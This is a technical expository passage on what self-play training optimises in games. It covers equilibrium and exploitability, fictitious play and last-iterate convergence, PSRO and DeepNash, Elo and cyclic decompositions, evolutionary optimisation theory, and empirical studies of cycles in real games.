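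Both sides of the equation equal the value of the game. In a symmetric game this value must be zero, because swapping the players reverses its sign but doesn't change the game. Since φ measures win rates relative to one half, a value of zero means that some mixture wins at least half its games, on average, against every opponent. That mixture is an equilibrium. In chess and Go, where players take turns and nothing is hidden, a policy that never randomises can be an equilibrium. Randomness matters in games with simultaneous moves, hidden cards or hidden pieces.

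Exploitability measures how far a policy or mixture falls short of this:

E(*p*) = max over *w* of φ(*w*, *p*) = (best opponent's win rate against *p*) − ½.

Exploitability is never negative, because a copy of *p* always scores zero against *p*. *A-PSRO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the negative of this quantity, which is a policy's payoff against its best opponent. It proves that in symmetric zero-sum games this payoff reaches its maximum, zero, exactly at equilibrium. The table gives the exploitability of some familiar policies, counting ties as half a win.

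| Policy | Best opponent | That opponent's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Always rock | Paper | 100% | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of rock, paper and scissors | Any | 50% | 0 |
| A | A or C | 50% | 0 |
| B | A | 80% | 0.3 |
| C | B | 80% | 0.3 |

By this standard, A is the best of the three invented policies, even in the pool with 60% C, where B has a higher win rate than A. The standard is less precise about the other two policies, ranking B and C equally even though B beats C in 80% of their games.

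Researchers often adopt exploitability because they have no specific pool of opponents to optimise against. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that a designer can maximise expected reward directly only against a particular opponent or distribution of opponents, and that a suitable distribution may not exist. A guarantee against the worst opponent does not require such a distribution. They add that in complex games, a policy with low exploitability tends to win reliably in practice even if its exploitability is above zero.

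### Answering the average of past play

A game can have a fixed standard of success that training doesn't optimize for. Each round of plain self-play looks for a policy that beats the current one, and no step checks how the new policy does against its worst-case opponent. A program that cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back has an exploitability of 0.5 in every round.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, differs only in that the learner plays the best response to the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. If it starts with rock, the best response is paper. Paper is still best against an even mixture of rock and paper, with a win rate of 75%. Against one part rock and two parts paper, paper and scissors each win two thirds of the time. If the learner switches moves whenever two are tied for best, it then plays scissors three times, rock three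 times and paper three times, and repeats that pattern forever.

The latest policy is therefore always a single throw, and its exploitability stays at 0.5. But the three throws become almost equally common in the record, and the exploitability of the average after *t* rounds is 1/(2*t*). After 100 rounds, the best opponent beats the average only 50.5% of the time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) builds on her result.

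The average can also converge under other learning methods, as long as their average regret shrinks to zero. The reason is short. Suppose a program plays the mixture *p*ₜ against its own copy in round *t*, so that it scores zero each time. If its average regret over T rounds is at most ε, then no fixed policy *w* would have averaged more than ε against the same opponents:

(1/T) · Σ φ(*w*, *p*ₜ) ≤ ε for every *w*.

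The left-hand side is *w*'s score against the average of all the mixtures, so the exploitability of that average is at most ε. The argument does not bound the exploitability of any single *p*ₜ. Indeed, *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the current mixtures of a broad family of learners are recurrent in zero-sum games.

The average can converge slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that under fictitious play the error would shrink at least as fast as 1/√*t*. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample that depends on adversarial tie-breaking, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) then gave a game with ten choices per player in which the error shrinks no faster than 1/∛*t*, with no ties after the first step. At that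 rate, halving the error takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four under Karlin's conjecture. The conjecture does hold for some games, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors among them.

Fictitious play is good evidence for the equilibrium view. Its objective changes each round, yet over the whole run the exploitability of the average of its policies falls towards zero. The final network, however, may be as exploitable as ever. To play the average, a program must keep its old policies and draw one at random before each game.

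Averaging the networks' parameters takes fewer computing resources. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a strategy game with hidden information, rewarding only wins and losses. A moving average of its parameters consistently played better than the latest ones. The finished program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. However, a network with averaged parameters need not behave like a random draw from the original networks, so the result about averages does not explain why averaging the parameters worked.

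### Making the latest policy converge

Designers usually want to use the final policy, and much recent theory is about getting that policy to converge. Plain self-play doesn't converge in the disc game. With steps of size η, it moves the learner at right angles to the line from the centre. Each step multiplies the learner's distance from the centre by √(1 + η²), so the learner slowly spirals away from the equilibrium.

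The extra-gradient method first takes a trial step. It works out the best direction against a copy at the trial point, then returns to where it started and takes its real step in that direction. The trial point is a little further round the circle, so the best direction there points slightly inwards. Each step now multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is less than 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 1,000 steps.

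*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists extra-gradient and a related "optimistic" method among those whose latest policy converges in zero-sum games. Several versions of multiplicative weights, a step-by-step analogue of the replicator equation, do not converge this way. The fastest possible convergence speed is still unknown, even for these games.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) uses the average more directly. It converts a learner whose average policy converges into one whose latest policy does. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) explains that the players run the original algorithm in the background but play close to the running average of its outputs. If players learn how each of their choices would have scored, the error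 shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

The problem is harder for players who see only the result of the choice they made. Their average policy can approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√*t*, but Fiegel and co-authors proved in 2025 that the latest policy's expected error can't shrink faster than 1/∛*t*. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average policy and a million for the latest. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the latest policy can also achieve the faster rate if each player sees what the opponent chose. A self-play program has that information, since it plays both sides. But these proofs assume the learner can adjust the probability of each choice separately. In a network, one parameter affects play in many positions at once, so the proofs do not apply to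 a program such as AlphaZero.

### Choosing the opponents or changing the reward

For games too large to write as a table, one approach is to choose the opponents so that learning to beat them leads towards equilibrium. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a version called policy-space response oracles. It is a form of self-play that keeps a growing library of policies and trains each new policy against a mixture of them. The program computes the mixture from the policies' results against one another.

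The kind of training depends on how the method weights the policies in its library. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play. The method can also use the equilibrium of the library, computed as if its members were the only policies in the game. Starting from rock, this version adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium of a library with only rock and paper, so scissors is added next. The equilibrium of the full library is the even mixture, which no policy beats, so the process stops.

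In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this always reaches an equilibrium if the program finds exact best replies, though it may have to go through every policy first. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate replies. An incomplete library's equilibrium can also be misleading. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a policy that appears to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet, just as rock looks dominated by paper until someone finds scissors. They tested these methods on games about dividing limited forces between battlefields, where cycles are common. Training against the library's equilibrium did much better than self-play, but only about as well as training against equal shares of the library. Keeping old opponents may therefore have mattered more than weighting them by an equilibrium.

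DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, changes the reward instead. Each Stratego player hides the identity of 40 pieces, so bluffing matters. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, considered minimising exploitability directly but judged it intractable, because it would mean finding the best opponent again and again during training. Their method starts from a reference policy, π_ref. If a player chooses move *a* and the opponent chooses *b*, the player's reward *r* becomes

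*r* − η · log[π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*)] + η · log[π′(*b*) / π′_ref(*b*)],

where π and π′ are the two players' current policies and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player thus pays for choosing a move more often than the reference does, and collects when the opponent does so. In this modified game the replicator equation no longer circles. It settles at one point, and Perolat and colleagues identify a quantity that falls all the way there. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so it becomes the new reference and the process starts again. For games small enough to write as a table, the successive points provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

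If the reward rule is the objective, DeepNash gets a new objective whenever its reference changes, whereas if the equilibrium is the objective, the changing rewards all serve that one objective. The second view fits the designers' purpose better, but nobody knows how close DeepNash came to its equilibrium. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people, which is evidence of strong play but doesn't measure its worst case. A later program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

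Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in five smaller games, including a form of liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared ordinary self-play with specialised methods, including versions of fictitious play, policy-space response oracles and the DeepNash algorithm. The ordinary methods rewarded winning, encouraged some randomness and limited the size of each update. Across 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised methods outperformed the ordinary ones.

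This suggests that training can approach equilibrium play without computing an equilibrium or keeping a library of old opponents. But the programs were trained to randomise their play as well as to win, and that probably matters. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are rather alike, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that all the methods might have improved with longer training.

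### Weak opponents and multiple equilibria

An equilibrium policy may win less often than another policy would against the same opponents. For example, the even mixture wins less often than paper against an opponent who always throws rock. Likewise, in the pool with 60% C, rewarding a program for winning favors a move from A to B, away from the equilibrium.

One reply is that exploiting an opponent requires knowing who the opponent is, and creates a weakness of its own. Always playing paper does well against rock but loses every game to scissors. Perolat and colleagues observe that preparing for the worst case typically works well against humans. This is a good reason to want an equilibrium policy, but it doesn't show that rewarding wins produces one. Even if a policy has a high win rate in training, an opponent it hasn't faced could beat it easily, and researchers have found such opponents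 even for very strong Go programs.

Another objection is that a game may have many equilibria. In the invented game, any mixture of A and C with at least half A is an equilibrium, because B wins no more than half its games against it. All these mixtures guarantee a win rate of at least 50%, but pure A wins 80% of its games against B, while an even mixture of A and C wins only 50%. Two policies can therefore meet the standard equally well and still have win rates 30 points apart against a weaker opponent.

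A defender can answer that a single objective needs only one criterion, which several policies may satisfy. The players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium policy to use, because any equilibrium policy for one side gives the same average result against any equilibrium policy for the other.

Moon's work shows that training can achieve the objective without ever settling on a policy. In one of the games, the first player picks heads or tails and wins 1 if the second player picks the same. The second player may instead give up ¼ to avoid the guess. Any policy that picks heads between a quarter and three quarters of the time is an equilibrium for the first player. In a simulation of fictitious play over 10,000 steps, the first player's average kept moving back and forth across that range. Moon proves that if the average starts outside the range, no tie-breaking rule would make it settle.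 Its exploitability still shrinks towards zero, so it meets the objective.

### More players and other payoffs

The minimax guarantee covers the central case of self-play, a two-player game scored only by who wins. It fails with a third player, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three flip fair coins, they are in equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing policy alone, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them agree always to choose the same side, the third player, still following the equilibrium policy, differs from them half the time and loses 1 per game on average.

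When payoffs are not zero-sum, two players can do badly even without collusion, because each may follow a different equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria for two approaching cars, but a driver who follows the first convention will crash into one who follows the second. Different equilibria may also give different payoffs, so "reach an equilibrium" no longer specifies how well anyone should do. Learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to one. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point to a more general result that no "uncoupled" learning method, in which players adjust without using one another's payoffs, reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

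## When winning reduces to a single scale of strength

The differences between the three views of the objective matter when a change of opponents changes which policy is best. In some games that never happens. If one ranking of policies holds against every opponent pool, it makes little difference whether the objective is the reward rule or the current win rate, because training favours the same policies either way.

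Such a ranking must hold against each opponent alone, since a pool may have only one member. If it does, it also holds for every pool, since mixing opponents cannot reverse it. In a table of win rates, no two rows may cross, meaning that one row cannot be higher than another against one opponent and lower against a different one. The rows for A and B in the invented game do cross, because B does better than A only against C.

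### Ratings that account for every result

Rows cannot cross if each policy has a rating *f*(*v*) and its advantage over an opponent is the difference between their ratings:

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

The win rate against a pool μ is then

W(*v*; μ) = ½ + *f*(*v*) − Σ μ(*w*) · *f*(*w*).

The last term is the pool's average rating, which is the same for every policy. A tougher pool therefore lowers every policy's win rate by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in such a game, a program could simply train against one fixed opponent throughout.

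Subtracting ratings does not work for win probabilities when games are lopsided. Suppose that P beats Q 90% of the time and Q beats R 90% of the time. Each has an advantage of 0.4, so P would need an advantage of 0.8 over R, or a win rate of 130%. The Elo model avoids this by passing the difference through an S-shaped curve:

P(*v* beats *w*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)))),

where the positive constant α sets the units of the scale. Under this formula the odds multiply. Odds of 9 to 1 for P over Q and for Q over R give 81 to 1 for P over R, or about 98.8%. The curve always rises, so a higher rating still means a higher win rate against every opponent, and therefore against every pool.

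The choice of opponent affects how much a better policy raises its win rate. With α = 1, policies rated 6 and 7 beat an opponent rated 0 in 99.75% and 99.91% of games, a difference that would take thousands of games to detect. Against each other, the higher-rated one wins 73%. Balduzzi and colleagues give this as the reason self-play suits such games, since the opponent's rating rises along with the learner's. The best direction for adjusting the parameters is the same against weak and equal opponents, but for the policy rated 6, the win rate's slope is about a hundred times steeper against an equal.

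Self-play in a rating game therefore produces a new scoring function at every round, but all of these functions rank the policies in the same order. If the objective changes only when the ranking does, it never changes. The equilibrium view gives the same order. The top-rated policy is the strongest opponent for every other policy, and it wins less often against higher-rated policies, so a policy's exploitability falls as its rating rises.

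### Splitting a game into ratings and a cycle

Few games fit this description exactly. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a rating game and a cyclic game. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each policy's advantages average to zero across all policies, so wins against some opponents balance losses against others.

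The average requires a weight for each policy. Once someone has chosen the weights μ, the ratings follow. Because the cyclic part averages to zero, a policy's rating is just its average advantage,

*f*(*v*) = Σ μ(*w*) · φ(*v*, *w*),

apart from a constant that one could add to every rating. In the game with A, B and C, equal weights give A the average of 0, 0.3 and 0, which is 0.1. B's average is 0 and C's is −0.1. The table compares these ratings with the actual results, in units of win probability minus one half.

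| Pairing | Actual advantage | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The remainder is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 0.2 each. This cycle is hard to see in the original results because A and C split their games. A would win 70% of those games on ratings alone, but the cycle cancels that advantage. The squares of the three advantages sum to 0.18 for the whole game, with 0.06 from the ratings and 0.12 from the cycle, so by this measure two thirds of the game is cyclic.

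These ratings measure the strength of A, B and C only relative to a particular pool of opponents. By the formula above, a policy's rating is its win rate against the weighted pool, minus one half. A has the highest rating under equal weights, but B does when C makes up 60% of the pool. Listing C three times and weighting every entry equally would have the same effect. In a pure rating game, changing the weights only shifts all the ratings by the same constant, but in any other game it can also change the differences between them, so choosing the weights is again a choice of opponents.

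The size of the cyclic part also depends on the units. Balduzzi and colleagues allow φ to be the logarithm of the odds instead of the win probability minus one half. The Elo game with P, Q and R has no cyclic part in log odds, but it has one of about 0.1 for each pairing in win probabilities, even though P is the best policy against every pool. A cyclic part is therefore not enough to show that the ranking depends on the opponents. For A, B and C, no change of units would remove the cyclic part, because A and C tie and would need equal ratings, yet B would have to be rated below A and above C.

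### Beating every rival without the highest win rate

An acyclic game has a weaker kind of order. If one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, then the first also beats the third, but the margins can be any size.

| Policy | Against K | Against L | Against M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| K | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| L | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| M | 40% | 10% | 50% |

K beats L and M in direct matches, and L beats M, so the order of strength is K, L, M. But L has the highest win rate in any pool where M makes up more than a quarter of the policies. When all three are equally common, L wins 60% of its games and K about 57%, so L is the better choice for a designer who wants wins against that pool.

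An Elo rating based on equal numbers of games between each pair would rank L above K and predict that L wins about 54% of their games, when L actually wins 40%. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail in this way even in some very simple acyclic games. The paper calls acyclic games "transitive", a word that Balduzzi and colleagues reserve for games in which the difference between two players' ratings determines their win probability. The paper's alternative ranking system predicted results in real game data better than Elo did.

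*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) shows that Elo does preserve the order if one first transforms the results with a suitable invertible function. As an illustration, taking cube roots changes the advantages of 0.1 and 0.4 to about 0.46 and 0.74, which makes L's large margin over M count for less. The average advantages are then 0.31 for K, 0.09 for L and −0.40 for M, which is the right order. The transformation recovers who beats whom, but L still wins more games than K against a pool with many copies of M.

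For self-play against the newest copy, the order that matters is that of direct matches. Each new policy must beat its predecessor, so in an acyclic game it always stands higher in that order, and training can never return to an earlier policy. Starting from M, the program moves to L, which has the best score against M, and then to K. L has a higher win rate than K at the first step and a lower one at the second, but both steps go up the same scale. Keeping old opponents can interfere with this climb. If K, L and M are equally common in the library, a program that already has K would raise its win rate by going back to L.

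### When evolution maximises something

Ecologists have asked a similar question about natural selection. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, prove that evolution maximises some quantity ψ if and only if

sign[ρ(*X*, *E*)] = sign[ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*)].

*X* is a type's strategy, meaning its inherited traits, such as the age at which it starts to breed. *E* is the environment, which includes everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. The type's fitness, ρ(*X*, *E*), is the average rate at which it would multiply in that environment while still too rare to alter it. The type spreads if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. The sign function shows only which of these happens, not how fast.

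On the right-hand side, ψ(*X*) and φ(*E*) are single numbers for the strategy and the quality of the environment, respectively. (This φ is unrelated to the function φ(*v*, *w*) for games.) Strategies and environments can be arbitrarily complicated, but each must reduce to one number for determining whether a type grows or shrinks.

The formula leads directly to a rule about newcomers. Suppose that a resident type *X* has settled at a steady level and so created the environment *E*. It neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so ρ(*X*, *E*) = 0. Then ψ(*X*) + φ(*E*) must also be zero, which gives φ(*E*) = −ψ(*X*). For a rare newcomer *Y*,

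sign[ρ(*Y*, *E*)] = sign[ψ(*Y*) − ψ(*X*)].

The newcomer therefore spreads exactly when its ψ is higher than the resident's.

The converse also holds because Metz and colleagues define "maximises" strictly, requiring ψ to predict the outcome for every set of available strategies, including every pair. If the strategy with the higher ψ wins in every pair, the signs must follow the rule for newcomers. Setting φ(*E*) to minus the resident's ψ then recovers the original formula.

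One of their examples is a population of birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive each winter, and birds without a site leave the population. If each nesting bird raises three young, the 100 nesters and 300 young leave 200 survivors to compete for the sites in spring. On average, each bird then replaces itself once a year. A rare newcomer that raises four young multiplies by 1.25 a year, so it spreads. Once all the birds raise four, 250 compete for the same 100 sites and the growth factor returns to 1, much as the score resets in self-play.

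Evolution in this example maximises the number of young, yet no population ends up growing faster than the one it replaced; only the crowding changes. Metz and colleagues show that whenever evolution maximises some ψ, it also minimises some measure of environmental quality. They call this a pessimisation principle, or *Verelendung* principle, after the German for "impoverishment".

### Growth rates and mixed populations

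The theorem resembles the result for rating games, but its condition is weaker. If "newcomer spreads" is read as "policy wins on average", the condition requires only that each policy can be given a number such that a policy with a higher number always beats one with a lower number. An acyclic game like the one with K, L and M meets this condition. In a population made up entirely of M, both K and L would spread, but L would spread faster, even though K has the higher ψ.

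Another example from Metz and colleagues has the same feature. A type's growth rate is ln *a* + *b* · φ(*E*), where *a* measures its reproduction in good conditions, *b* measures its sensitivity to bad ones, and φ(*E*) is negative and falls as crowding gets worse. Evolution maximises ψ = (ln *a*)/*b*. A fast-breeding type with ln *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 has a ψ of 1.5, and a hardy type with ln *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has a ψ of 2, so the hardy type wins. In mild crowding, with φ(*E*) = −0.5, the fast breeder grows at 2 and the hardy type at 1.5, so someone who measured growth rates at this stage would pick the wrong winner. Once the fast breeder has filled the environment, φ(*E*) is −1.5, and the fast breeder stops growing while the hardy type can still grow at 0.5.

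Metz and colleagues treat separately the stricter case in which types have the same ranking by growth rate in every constant environment. This happens when the environment only adds a death rate that is equal for everyone, so that

*r*(*X*, *E*) = *r*(*X*, *E*₀) − μ(*E*),

where *r* is the growth rate, *E*₀ is the environment before the species arrived and μ(*E*) is the added death rate. Here the closer parallel is with a rating game, since the environment lowers every type's score equally. The birds fit this parallel too. A newcomer's growth rate is the logarithm of one plus its number of young, minus the same quantity for the resident, which is a difference in ratings.

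An earlier version of the paper with the same main title, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), restricted *E* to environments created by a single resident type. The 2008 version also allows several coexisting types, provided that their community has settled and each type's long-run growth rate is zero. The formula then implies that all the resident types have the same ψ, and that a newcomer spreads if its ψ is higher. The theorem still excludes arbitrary mixtures that have not settled.

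An opponent pool can be such a mixture. Suppose half the pool is copies of a champion and half is copies of a novice. One policy, the specialist, wins 60% of its games against the novice but only 10% against the champion. Another, the all-rounder, wins 90% against the novice and 40% against the champion, but loses to the specialist in direct matches. The game is acyclic, with the champion first, then the specialist, the all-rounder and the novice. But in this pool the specialist wins 35% of its games and the all-rounder 65%, so the all-rounder spreads and the specialist declines, even though the specialist ranks higher. The theorem does not apply because the champion would soon displace the novice, so the two could never form a settled community. A designer who keeps both in a training library, however, can maintain this mixture indefinitely.

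Games and ecology also differ in how easily an order can arise. Metz and colleagues give a practical two-part test for one. If one type can invade another, the other must be unable to invade it in return, and invasions must form no cycles. A zero-sum game passes the first part automatically, because a win for one policy is a loss for the other. In nature, two types may each do well when rare, so both can persist. Passing the first part does not rule out rock-paper-scissors cycles, as shown by a case credited to Éva Kisdi in the lecture slides *When does evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann).

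The slides also distinguish a ψ that works for every set of strategies from a quantity that merely rises during one course of evolution. In the game with A, B and C, if C is assigned 1, B 2 and A 3, the number rises at every step as self-play moves from C to B to A. But if A and C were the only policies available, A's higher number would mean that A displaces C, and the two actually tie. No other numbers would fix this, because the tie requires equal values for A and C while the other results place B between them. A score that rises over a training run is therefore weaker evidence of a single objective than it may seem.

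Small changes to an ecological model can create or destroy the order. In an example from the slides, strains of a disease differ in how easily they spread, β, and in the extra deaths they cause, α. A strain's growth rate is β*S* − α − *d*, where *S* is the density of people it could still infect and *d* is the death rate from other causes. If crowding raises that death rate, so that *d* = *d*₀ + κ*S*, where κ is the effect of crowding, the strain grows when *S* exceeds (α + *d*₀)/(β − κ), assuming that β is greater than κ. The environment affects strains only through *S*, and evolution minimises that threshold. But if infected people also add to the crowding, *d* depends on their number too. The environment then affects strains through two numbers, and there is no quantity that evolution maximises.

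Metz and colleagues think the simple case is exceptional and suspect that it appears so often in published models because of how biologists build them, though the proof establishes neither claim. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) note that it is still unclear how the theorem's mathematical conditions translate into biological ones, which makes it hard to estimate how often real populations meet them.

### Potential games

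Rating games belong to a larger class called potential games. In an exact potential game, when one player alone switches policy, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a single function Φ of all the players' policies. For example, if two approaching drivers both want to follow the same convention, Φ can be 1 when they match and 0 when they don't.

It is less obvious that opponents could share such a function. But when φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), the sum of the ratings works:

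Φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) + *f*(*w*).

If either player switches to a policy rated 0.1 higher, that player's payoff and the potential Φ both rise by 0.1. Self-play in a rating game can therefore raise Φ throughout the run while the average win rate stays at 50%. Among symmetric zero-sum games, only those whose payoff is the difference between the players' ratings have an exact potential. Because the two payoffs are opposites, one function can match the changes in both only if the gain from switching policy is the same against every opponent.

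Elo games meet a looser condition, having an *ordinal* potential, a function that rises, falls or stays level with the switching player's payoff, though not necessarily by the same amount. Acyclic games may not have one. Suppose the players start with K against M in the earlier table. The first player gains by switching to L, raising its win rate from 60% to 90%. The second then gains by switching from M to L, from 10% to 50%. The first gains again by returning to K, from 50% to 60%, and the second can return to M without changing its win rate, since both L and M win 40% against K. The players are back where they started after three gains and no losses, so no function can rise with each gain and stay level at the last step. Vadori and Savani therefore characterise acyclic games by a weaker variant of the ordinal potential.

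Lechon-Alonso and colleagues stress that potential games are a narrow class. A typical game combines a potential part with a "harmonic" part, in which incentives form cycles. A game with any harmonic part cannot be reduced exactly to maximising one function.

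## What happens when the rule stays fixed and the opponents change

Few games reduce exactly to one scale of strength, but this may matter little if training never reaches the policies that don't fit the scale. Researchers have measured the skill levels at which cycles occur, and have run training experiments that vary the opponents while keeping the reward for winning the same.

### Where real games are cyclic

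Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, in which each policy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a construction that works in most games with many moves. Each policy has its own number, and all of them share a table of who should beat whom. Early in the game, each policy signals its number through its choice of moves. Both then look up the pairing in the table, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle.

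The length of the cycle depends on how much information the players can exchange while either could still win. In Go, each player can fill its own half of the board without capturing anything, and the order in which it places 180 stones can encode more than 1,000 bits. Both results remain possible because either player can still resign afterwards. In noughts and crosses, players can exchange only about 5.6 bits, but that is enough for any pattern of results among 47 policies. In ten minutes of StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, they can exchange at least 36,000 bits.

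So no single rating can rank every possible Go policy. But nobody would choose to play the policies in this proof, and the cycle depends on deliberate losing, which a reward for winning discourages. The proof doesn't show whether cycles also exist among policies that try to win.

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among policies of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom because few policies lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles of play and each does well against some of the others. It narrows again towards the tip, where results depend increasingly on skill rather than style.

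To measure the width, they sort policies into clusters. The first cluster contains every policy that the game's equilibrium mixture uses. If there are several equilibria, they take the one that spreads its weight most evenly. They then remove those policies, form the next cluster from the equilibrium of the rest, and repeat until none remain. Rock-paper-scissors gives one cluster of three. The acyclic game with K, L and M gives three clusters of one, in order of strength.

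However, a large cluster need not contain a cycle. In the game with A, B and C, the most even equilibrium is half A and half C, so those two form the first cluster and B forms the second. This ranks C above B, although B beats C 80% of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues prove only that a higher cluster as a whole at least ties with a lower one if each side can mix its policies.

Even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ policies, too many to list, so they sampled about 1,000 players per game. Most were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some tried to lose. For StarCraft they used policies from an existing training run. All nine real games they measured, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, had the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength. The clusters shrank towards the top but didn't disappear. In Blotto, the game about dividing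 forces between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength because a good player must mix more and more plans.

This supports the view that self-play has a single objective, because it suggests that the choice of opponents matters less as players improve. But the samples came mostly from ordinary search programs, so a strange policy that beats strong players and loses to weak ones would be easy to miss, and one such policy is enough to create a cycle near the top.

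Records of human play show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The researchers grouped players by Elo rating, treated each group as one player, and compared the groups' results. Clusters were largest at middling ratings, and three-way cycles were most common among groups that won 40% to 60% of their games on average.

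Some of these cycles may be accidental. A group in the middle has near-equals both above and below it, so a few lucky results can make it appear to be part of a cycle, whereas the best group has close rivals only below it. When two groups had never met, Li and colleagues used a prediction from the Elo formula, which cannot produce cycles by itself. Grouping players by rating could also hide real cycles, because it averages out individual styles.

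Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a xiangqi program trained with the AlphaZero method, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% (their text misprints the winner of the third pairing). Each pair played at least 100 games. Two equal players could easily produce a 54% result over 100 games, so the cycle is suggestive at best. If it is real, self-play against the newest copy can produce a version that loses to an earlier one, even in a board game with no hidden information.

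### How many old opponents are enough

No experiment can show which of three things should be called the "objective". But if the opponent pool sets the objective, we should expect different pools to produce different policies. If very different pools lead to similar policies, the game and its reward rule mostly determine the policy, which fits the other two views better.

Czarnecki and colleagues started with a pool of the weakest policies they had sampled. At each step they replaced the oldest member with a policy that beat the pool on average, always choosing the weakest one that qualified so that the process could not jump straight to the strongest policies. Small pools cycled in every real game. Larger pools reached stronger policies before they stopped improving, and once the pool passed a certain size, the process reached the strongest policies in almost all the games. No pool was large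 enough in the disc game, but a pool of one was enough in a game that follows the Elo formula.

The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so whether the process made progress depended on the size of the opponent pool. Once the pool passed a critical size, enlarging it further made little difference to the final result. A strong dependence on opponents can therefore become weak as the pool broadens, at least when a program only has to pick from a fixed list of policies.

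The critical size should also depend on where training starts. A program that begins by imitating people, or that searches ahead as AlphaZero does, starts higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest this is why some programs have managed with simple self-play while others needed a large collection of opponents. Their explanation assumes that those programs came close to the best possible play.

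Balduzzi and colleagues trained new policies in their experiments instead of picking them from a list. In their version of Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5, 5 and 0 beats 4, 3 and 3, which beats 6, 2 and 2, which beats 5, 5 and 0. Every method had the same training budget, measured in calls to the oracle.

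Plain self-play did badly in this game partly because the comparison set its final policy alone against the whole library of policies that each other method had built. If a policy always splits its coins the same way, an opponent can give up the area where that policy placed the most and narrowly win the other two. Playing from a library can avoid this because the split can vary. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every policy that self-play had produced during training, self-play slightly outperformed both training against equal shares of the library and training against the library's equilibrium. In a related game with continuous choices, self-play still came last, but by a smaller margin.

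Self-play had evidently produced useful policies and then replaced them. The method that did best in both games trained each policy in the library's equilibrium only against opponents it already beat or tied. This encouraged specialists, and the rest of the library could cover their weaknesses.

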